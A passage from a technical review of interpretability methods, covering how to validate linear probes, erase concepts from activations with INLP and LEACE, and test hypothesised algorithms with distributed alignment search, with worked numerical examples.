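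More training data from the same source doesn't fix a probe's poor performance on new kinds of data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes to detect several types of lie and tested them on types absent from training. In one setting, with 3,000 training examples on Llama, AUROC was 0.18 to 0.49 lower on the new types than on the training types. Performance on new types held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined, while performance on the training types kept rising. A researcher who picks the training-set size using examples of the training types would therefore pick one too large for detecting new types.

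A probe can also score lower on new data because the data contain less information about the quantity it predicts. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies, a task where the best possible score can be computed. On a new mix of studies, the R² of a probe for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best possible R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² is not evidence that the network's representation got worse.

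### Splits, layer choice and intervals

Activations from the same text resemble each other, so with a random split a probe can score well by recognising texts from its training set. The chain-of-thought study collected 1.77 million LLaMA activations per layer from 9,120 questions, so it assigned whole questions to five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. Similarly, an Othello study should split its data by game, and a study of songs should split by artist.

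The number of texts also limits precision. Suppose 250 questions supply 185 activations each, and activations from the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 46,250 activations then estimate an average about as precisely as 46,250/(1 + 184 × 0.5), or 497, independent ones. A confidence interval computed as if all 46,250 were independent would be nearly ten times too narrow. Resampling whole questions instead of single activations accounts for this correlation. Garg resamples whole games for Othello and whole building complexes for New York City.

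Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates the score. If a property cannot be read at any of a model's 32 layers, a probe's accuracy on 200 balanced test examples varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The best of 32 independent results would average about 0.57. Probes at nearby layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller but not zero.

To keep layer selection separate from the final test, Garg split the Othello games 60/20/20, fitted the probes on the first part and selected the layer on the second. After refitting on both, Garg scored the chosen probe once on the third. The penalty should also be chosen without the test data, and in the chain-of-thought study it was chosen using only the four training groups. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) chose a range of layers, from 50% to 90% of the model's depth,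 rather than a single layer, because the lower end of selectivity across seeds, models and countries was highest there. This favours layers that work reliably over one that does best in a single run.

To test whether a probe beats chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, refit the probe each time, and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

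It is essential to refit the probe for each shuffle. In Braun's simulations, resampling the test items while keeping the probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 9% of runs, compared with about 2% for refitted probes. Ridge regression makes refitting fast, because its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. For 1,000 items per set and activations of width 2,048, Braun ran 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds and estimated that ordinary refitting would have taken 1.9 hours.

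A baseline estimated from data is itself uncertain. Braun tested models whose developers had deliberately put items from a question-answering benchmark into their training data. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075. However, the correction for surface differences varied more across eight random splits than the probe's score did under shuffled labels, and including this variation raised p to 0.0745. The result was also suspicious because it came from a model that had seen the items 7 times, while a model that had seen them 50 times showed no significant effect.

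### What a failed probe shows

A probe may score low even when the network represents the property, because the network represents it in another form or place or because the researcher fitted the probe badly.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a linear probe that performed poorly because it was badly fitted. Its median AUROC across 12 datasets was 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, had 0.944. The paper attributes the difference to learning rates, batch sizes and penalties tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times more parameters. It is sensible to fit a plain logistic regression with a tuned penalty before reporting that a linear probe fails.

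A score well below chance differs from a score at chance because reversing the probe's answers would make it useful. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites two groups whose truth probes had AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374. In its own experiments, truth remained perfectly readable (1.000) at a position where a probe fitted in a different context performed poorly. If the instructions in the training data always call for the true answer, "true" and "what the instructions call for" are the same label, and a probe may learn either one. If it learns the second, its score falls below chance when the instructions call for false answers.

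The label may also have no single direction that works for all inputs. On one cause-and-effect task, the chain-of-thought probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. The researchers also built a separate direction for each question from the averages of its recovering and failed activations. Turning the model's activation towards that direction raised the model's accuracy on the task from 56% to 86%. The recovering activations evidently contained something useful, but the directions had an advantage because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which activations were recovering.

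A negative result is more informative when the researcher states how large an effect the test could have detected. Researchers can estimate this by planting an artificial signal of known size in the activations and checking whether the probe detects it. In Braun's simulations, the contamination test detected a planted signal 80% of the time once the signal raised accuracy by one to two points. The test found no contamination in the model that had seen the items 50 times, which suggests that any signal of this kind was small. This result is little evidence against signals that are nonlinear or appear elsewhere in the network.

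Replacing the activations a probe reads can also strengthen a negative result. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026, *Cosine Misleads*) studied image-and-text models that produce a few internal vectors, called latent tokens, before answering. In five versions of one model, linear probes predicted the correct answer with 33–42% accuracy from the latent tokens and 49–69% from the activation that produces the answer. The lower score could have meant that the latent tokens store the answer nonlinearly. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise or tokens from another example, the models' accuracy changed by at most about four percentage points. Even if the latent tokens store the answer in another form, the models hardly depend on them.

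## Removing what the probe reads to test whether the model uses it

A network can encode a property that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They built similar training sets in which all subjects or all objects were singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of networks on equally many ordinary pairs. They then fitted a small nonlinear probe to predict tense or number from each network's sentence vectors, using sentences in both tenses or with both singular and plural nouns.

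The table gives the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied in training | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
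| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe did equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network. Much of its success came from the pretrained word vectors, which already reflect tense and number. Even without them, the scores stayed above chance and didn't depend on the training set.

In a synthetic version, the networks judged whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect the c well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

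A more direct test of whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the activations while the model runs and measure how much worse the output gets.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest removal deletes the probe's direction. For a unit vector w, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the inner product is 2, so removing the component of h along w gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This is perpendicular to w, so after the same step is applied to every input, the old probe gives them all the same score. Many researchers read a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it uses the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

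Both inferences assume that the deletion removed the property. Deletion doesn't remove it when two units both encode y, as in Jiang's example, and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that unit leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model then fails if later layers read the first unit, and its output doesn't change if they read the second.

Jiang tested for this by fitting a new probe to the edited activations. He used four-layer models with activations of width 128, in five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs. The models learned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), combine permutations of three objects, or track the nesting depth of brackets. He trained each combination of architecture and task four times, for 60 runs in total. After he deleted one direction, the new probe came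 within 0.02 of the original score in 58 runs. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the model needs the property. This is clearly right for a small drop, but a large drop is still evidence that the model uses what was deleted, provided that deleting comparable random directions does little harm. In the two-copy example, a model that fails after losing the first copy was using that copy, but we don't know whether it could have relied on the other one instead.

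### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed deleting directions until no linear classifier finds anything left to read. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's null space, which is the set of vectors that it scores as zero. For a yes-or-no property, this deletes one direction. With more classes, it deletes the subspace that the classifier's weight vectors span.
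3. Fit a new classifier to the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common label.
5. Combine all the deletions into one projection matrix.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined matrix is itself a projection and removes everything that any of the fitted classifiers read. There is no proof that the procedure stops at the right point, because that depends on how well the researcher fits the last classifier.

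"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) tested iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses, on word vectors with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

INLP can also remove much more information than the property. In the toy network with activation (y + n, n), deleting the perfect filter (1, −1) leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2), from which a new probe can still guess y correctly about 57% of the time. The second round deletes (1, 1), leaving (0, 0). A later component that depends on n would then fail, even if it never used y.

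### Erasing a property in closed form

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for linear erasure. No linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. This covers probes trained with logistic regression or least squares, since both use convex losses.

If all the classes have the same average activation, a linear probe gives them the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, so the probe can do no better than one that gives every input that shared average score.

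For a yes-or-no property, deleting a single direction works if that direction is δ, the difference between the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors. Deleting δ once blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. Jiang deleted the probe's weight vector, which is a filter, so his result doesn't show that deleting the pattern would have failed.

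The LEACE method (short for least-squares concept erasure) goes a step further and asks which map equalises the averages with the smallest change. The general formula subtracts the mean, whitens the activations, projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the whitening. For two classes it reduces to

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The fraction measures the property with the filter Σ⁻¹δ, and the formula then subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. In the toy network, it measures y exactly and subtracts it from the first unit.

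| Method | Toy activation afterwards | Can a linear probe still read y? | What happens to the noise n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the filter (1, −1) | (n + y/2, n + y/2) | Yes, with 57% accuracy | Both units keep it, mixed with y |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | No | Both units lose it |
| Delete the difference of means (1, 0) | (0, n) | No | The first unit loses it |
| LEACE | (n, n) | No | Both units keep it |

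Among all affine maps that equalise the class averages, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations under any inner product, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which lengths and angles in the activation space are meaningful. For k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

The guarantee is narrower than "no linear information" may suggest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when both classes have the same average. Suppose three positives score 1, 1 and −2 and three negatives all score 0. Both classes average 0, and a logistic regression fitted to these scores would learn a weight of zero. But a cut-off of 0.5 labels five of the six examples correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. The averages are also equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, and will differ slightly on a new sample.

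### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined erasure with a test of the model's behaviour. They applied INLP to the final-layer activations of BERT, which have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They added two controls:

- To measure how much damage any deletion does, they removed the same number of random directions.
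- To check whether the erasure had removed more than the property, they gave the model the correct label for each word as an extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage.

The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, when the input included the word it had to predict. Without any deletion, its accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Linear probe | Directions removed | Word prediction, random deletion | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, label given back |
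|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A linear probe predicted phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but erasing the boundary information slightly improved the model's word prediction. In contrast, erasing part-of-speech information (12 tags) lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five.

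Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels matter for word prediction, but their evidence for this is weak. Erasing the labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing that many dimensions at random lowered it by 82. Giving the labels back to the model also didn't restore its accuracy.

When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced its accuracy far more on grammatical words than on nouns. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense if the model uses part of speech to decide what kind of word is missing, since knowing that the word is a determiner leaves only a handful of options, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

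*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment but removes fewer dimensions. INLP took out 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still hadn't fully removed the part-of-speech information, while LEACE needed to take out only 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also changed which layer appeared to matter most. Since INLP deleted almost half the space, its peak is a poor guide to where BERT uses part of speech.

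### Removing a whole subspace

Jiang replaced single-direction deletion with INLP and again compared it with removing random subspaces of the same size. He reports relative drops, (clean accuracy − edited accuracy)/(clean accuracy − chance), so 1 means accuracy fell to chance. On parity and permutations, INLP caused relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces caused drops of at most 0.039.

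The contrast with deleting one direction is less certain. Jiang reports in the main text that deleting a single direction lowers performance on these tasks by no more than 4.9%, but in an appendix he reports drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

He also fine-tuned two small pretrained models and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions.

| Task | Model | Probe before | New probe after | Drop, erased subspace | Drop, random subspace |
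|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On parity, both models clearly depended on the erased directions. The erasure was only partial, since new probes fell to chance (0.5 on parity and 0.09 on bracket depth) in only 4 of the 16 runs. Much of Pythia's drop on bracket depth is unrelated to the property, because erasing a random subspace of the same size lowered its performance by 0.418.

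The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The study has a single author and uses small models trained on artificial tasks, so its effect sizes may not carry over to large language models, but the refit check doesn't depend on model size.

On bracket depth, Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting the probe's direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7%. Deletion did the most harm four layers earlier, where it lowered accuracy by 46%. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe could therefore miss the layer where the model depends on the direction.

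### Erasure also removes correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe rarely isolates the property. They prove that even when some features predict a concept perfectly, a probe that maximises the margin between the classes will also use correlated features if those features separate the hardest examples. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution when the classes are separable.

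Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender. A classifier uses only the first coordinate, so it ignores gender. If the gender probe has the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), deleting that direction changes (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). The two people had the same profession value, but the classifier now assigns them to different professions because of their gender. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher using amnesic probing would count the fall as evidence that the classifier had been using gender.

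In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that as the correlation between the main task and the concept grew, INLP removed more of the features the task needed, until the classifier did no better than chance.

LEACE avoids the slanted direction, but the correlation between profession and gender still affects it. Suppose the profession coordinate is 1 or −1 and averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Any map that hides gender from linear probes has to make these averages equal. If the second coordinate encodes gender exactly, LEACE subtracts 0.6 from every woman's profession coordinate and adds 0.6 to every man's. Differences within each group remain, but the model loses whatever part of profession could be predicted from gender.

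Giving the label back, as Elazar and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because the erasure may have removed other things even if accuracy recovers. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a variant called SPLINCE keeps the linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label, but the researcher must know which correlated property to protect. The most reliable remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which the correlated properties are balanced, where such data exist.

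### Nonlinear traces and recomputation

A model may keep its accuracy after erasure because it reads the property nonlinearly. The 85% a small network recovered from the word vectors shows how much can remain. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, because the property could in principle be encrypted. Jiang cites work from 2022 in which erasure that blocked one nonlinear classifier failed to block another.

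One of his own runs may be such a case. After INLP deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a four-layer Mamba model, a new probe for parity scored 0.514, about chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. Little computation follows the last layer, so the model had little chance to recompute parity. But the normalisation before the output is nonlinear and could have exposed information that no linear probe could read.

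A model is more likely to recompute erased information when the erasure happens at an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags at one layer of BERT and fitted probes to the layers after it. When they erased at one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored 6 to 13 points lower than usual. When they erased at one of the upper layers, the scores dropped by 17 to 46 points.

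Erasing at every layer leaves less room for this. *LEACE* calls the procedure concept scrubbing. The researcher fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, fits an eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model wouldn't work, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte after scrubbing part of speech (lower is better). The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

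| Model | Unedited | Random subspaces | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

These models evidently depend on directions that carry part of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should beat that predictor, so some of the drop in performance must come from other damage.

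The random subspaces may also be too weak a control. They have the right number of dimensions, but a few random directions out of thousands usually account for little of the activations' variance, while differences between class averages can account for a lot. In his single-direction tests, Jiang addressed this by choosing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting those directions lowered performance by at most 0.004.

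### Deleting, adding and rotating

Deleting a direction tests whether the model needs the activation's component along it. Adding a multiple of the direction tests whether increasing that component changes the output, as in the Othello edits. A researcher can also change the component along w while keeping the activation's length fixed. The simplest way is a reflection, h′ = h − 2(h·w)w, which reverses the sign of the component and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. A proper rotation must also change the component along another direction.

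The table shows the result of applying each edit to h = (3, 4) with w = (1, 0). The last column, the second coordinate divided by the activation's length, shows how strongly a later component would read an unrelated property after normalisation. Before any edit, this value is 4/5 = 0.8.

| Edit | Result | Length | Second coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the component along w | (0, 4) | 4 | 1.0 |
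| Add 9w | (12, 4) | 12.6 | 0.32 |
| Reflect | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Rotate by a quarter turn | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0.6 |

Adding 9w leaves the second coordinate at 4, but its normalised value drops by more than half. If the output changes, the cause could be the added direction or the weakening of everything else. An unusually long activation also reduces the influence of later layers, because the vectors they add to it are still roughly their normal size. Deletion has the opposite effect because it shortens the activation, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left.

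Kumar and colleagues show that each INLP projection shortens the activation and that repeated projections can shrink it to zero. If activations varied equally in every direction, deleting 256 of 768 dimensions would leave 82% of the length, and deleting 738 would leave 20%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes projecting with the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead, which doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

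An edited activation can keep its original length and still be unlike anything the model produces, as (−4, 3) may be. Setting the component along w to 0 can cause the same problem. If one class averages 9 along w and the other 11, this puts every activation far outside both classes. Setting the component to the overall average of 10 is safer, and the LEACE formula does this by subtracting μ first. Another way to stay within the normal range is to swap in the component from another input, as researchers do when they test a hypothesised algorithm.

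### Steps for an erasure test

1. Fit the probe and make the edit on exactly the same activation. Software libraries can get this wrong silently. For Pythia models, for example, a widely used library returns the last layer's activation after the final normalisation, while an edit to the last block's output acts before it.
2. Fit an eraser on training data, balanced for correlated properties if possible. Start with LEACE. If you use INLP, record how many directions it removed.
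3. Run the model with the erasure on held-out inputs and measure the drop in accuracy relative to chance.
4. Fit a new linear probe to the edited activations, and a small nonlinear one as well. Repeat at a few later layers to see whether the model recomputes the property.
5. Delete several random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and with similar variance where you can find them. Measure the drop for each.
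6. Compare the average length of the activations before and after every edit. If the erasure changes it much more than the random deletions do, add a control that changes the length by the same amount.
7. Report the new probe's score next to the model's drop, together with the drops from the random subspaces, and interpret them jointly.

| New linear probe | Drop compared with random subspaces | What you can conclude |
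|---|---|---|
| At chance | Much larger | The model needs the property in linear form at this layer, or something that correlates with it |
| At chance | About the same | The model doesn't need the linear form here, but may read a nonlinear trace or recompute the property |
| Above chance | Much larger | The output depends on the deleted directions, but the model might still manage without the property |
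| Above chance | About the same | Nothing about whether the model uses the property |

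## Rotations, linear maps and nonlinear maps in tests of a hypothesised algorithm

An erasure test can show that a model performs worse when a property is erased. A hypothesis about how the model solves the whole task allows a more specific test, because the hypothesis predicts which wrong answer the model should give after a particular edit.

One plausible algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries a one if the ones digits come to more than 9. For 27 + 64 the ones digits come to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If a model works this way, setting its carry to 0 and leaving everything else alone should make it answer 81. A researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies the part of the activation that holds the carry from a problem where the carry is 0, such as 18 + 11 = 29. It is hard to find which part of the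 activation that is.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search, which finds the part to copy by gradient descent. For the carry it works like this:

1. Write down the algorithm and choose one of its inner variables, here the carry.
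2. Choose a layer and a token position. The last token of the problem is a natural choice, because by then the model has read both numbers.
3. Pick two problems, a base (27 + 64) and a source (18 + 11). Run the algorithm on the base with the source's carry. It gives 81, which becomes the target.
4. Run the network on both problems and multiply each activation by the same rotation matrix R.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with the source's. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation from the edited activation.
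6. Adjust R so that the network gives the target a higher probability. The network's own weights stay frozen. Repeat for many pairs.
7. On held-out pairs, count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If k = 1 and r is the first row of R, steps 4 and 5 reduce to

h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] r.

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (−1, 2). The inner products of h_base and h_source with r are 2 and 1, so h′ = (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). The inner product of h′ with r is 1, the same as the source's, and its component perpendicular to r is the same as that of h_base.

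Unlike a probe, the rotation is trained on the network's own output, so a high score is evidence that the swapped coordinates affect the answer. The score needs a baseline, because a swap that does nothing still matches the algorithm whenever the two problems have the same carry. This happens 50% of the time if half of all problems have a carry and the pairs are random.

The researcher also has to choose k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoided a manual search by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, which sets how much of the source's value to swap in.

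In their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables, one for whether two inputs are equal and one for whether one word entails another. Inside the subspaces, the equality variable did not break down into representations of the two inputs, but the entailment variable did break down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score therefore did not establish what the network represented, because later layers can also compute entailment from a subspace that stores both words.

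Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect score on every variable would mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. This condition is hard to meet with a fixed set of coordinates, but much easier when the researcher can choose the coordinates freely.

### Four families of map

The rotation in step 4 is one kind of alignment map, an invertible map from activations to new coordinates. Other kinds differ in what a swap of one coordinate can do. For any invertible matrix A, the swap becomes

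h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the first row of A and w is the first column of its inverse. The map reads along r and writes along w.

| Map | Reads along | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (no map) | One unit | The same unit |
| Rotation | Any direction | The same direction |
| Invertible linear map | Any direction r | Any direction w with r·w = 1 |
| Invertible nonlinear map | Any curve or surface | Depends on the activation |

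Linear maps include rotations, and nonlinear maps include linear ones. Linear maps are worth testing because it is sometimes correct to read along one direction and write along another. In the toy network with activation (y + n, n), the filter for y is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Suppose the base has y = −1 and n = 2, which gives (1, 2), and the source has y = 1 and n = 0, which gives (1, 0). A linear map that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 0) turns the base into (3, 2), which is what the network would have produced for y = 1 with the same noise. A rotation that reads along (1, −1) must also write along it, which gives (2, 1). This has the right y, but the second unit now holds n = 1 instead of 2, so any later component that needs n will get the wrong value. A rotation can therefore score low just because the filter and the pattern differ.

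### What an unrestricted map can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens at the bottom of this table, where the map can be any invertible function. They proved that it can then align any network with any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
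- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable in a matching order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows roughly how the proof works. Each activation belongs to only one problem, so a map can put that problem's carry in the first coordinate and a code for the whole problem in the rest. After the swap, the coordinates combine a carry of 0 with the code for 27 + 64. No real problem has that combination, so the map can send it to any unused activation. If that activation makes the network answer 81, the map has done the arithmetic and the network only outputs the result.

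Pimentel and colleagues' argument about unrestricted probes also relies on the second assumption. Similarly, without limits on the map, an interchange intervention reveals nothing specific to the network.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that one can be trained, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. Their first network had three layers of 16 units. Its input was two pairs of short vectors, and its task was to determine whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They compared single neurons, rotations and, as the nonlinear map, a reversible neural network. They call the rotations linear maps, though they require the matrix to be orthogonal.

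With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities dropped sharply at the third layer, which would have led a researcher to conclude that the variables are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex nonlinear map still got above 80% on an untrained copy of the network, which can't do the task. The proof assumes a network that solves its task, so this result goes beyond the theorem.

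All three kinds of map stayed near 50% for one algorithm, in which the inner variable is a copy of the first vector instead of an equality. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the size of their nonlinear map. Trained on only 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but on the full 1.28 million it never passed 55% even on the training data. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training may fail to find it.

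In a related experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the formula "(a and b) or (b and c)" and another to use "b and (a or c)", where a, b and c are yes-or-no facts. The two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues then tested each network for both formulas, knowing which one it had been trained to use. The table gives approximate interchange intervention accuracy at the second layer.

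| Network trained to compute | Map | Score for "(a and b) or (b and c)" | Score for "b and (a or c)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Rotation | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Nonlinear | Near 1.0 | Near 1.0 |
| b and (a or c) | Rotation | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| b and (a or c) | Nonlinear | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Tests with a rotation identified the formula each network had learned, while tests with a nonlinear map could not distinguish between the formulas. This is the best evidence in the study for keeping maps simple, but training had pushed the variables in these networks into separate neurons, which makes them easiest to find with a rotation.

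### Language models and unseen names

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The hypothesised inner variable is whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

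The nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It was less accurate on the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models but still aligned them, even though they never learn the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

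Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations as the faithful choice but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. They call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. A rotation will miss any property that a network stores nonlinearly, but once the map may be nonlinear, there is no principled limit on its capacity. Research on probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it.

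The paper's appendix partly addresses this. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the two sets used separate names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and the rotation still did reasonably well. The nonlinear map's perfect score on the untrained model in the main experiment evidently depended on having seen the names in training, just as a probe's score can depend on memorised words.

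I don't think this justifies using nonlinear maps in general, because testing on held-out names exposed only one kind of memorisation in one kind of task. In the small networks, the inputs were random vectors, so practically every test input was new, but the nonlinear map still scored above 80% on an untrained network.

### A linear swap that wakes a dormant unit

Using only linear maps avoids the theorem but doesn't guarantee a faithful result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three hidden units, in which swapping values along a single direction appears to identify the network's variable but doesn't.

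The effect occurs in a simple network whose three units hold (x, 0, x) for an input x and whose output is 2 × (second unit) + (third unit). The network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output, and the second unit would affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The edited activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been replaced by 5. Yet the direction doesn't involve the third unit, which alone produced the output before the edit. The swap changes the output because the first unit varies with x, although it doesn't affect the output itself, and the direction turns part of that variation into a change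 in the second unit, which does affect the output but is zero without the edit.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and swap along what is left. In the example, only (0, 1, 0) is left. Both inputs have 0 there, so the output stays at 1, which shows that the effect was an illusion. The second is to compare how much ordinary inputs vary along the two parts. Here they vary along the ignored part but not along the part that drives the output.

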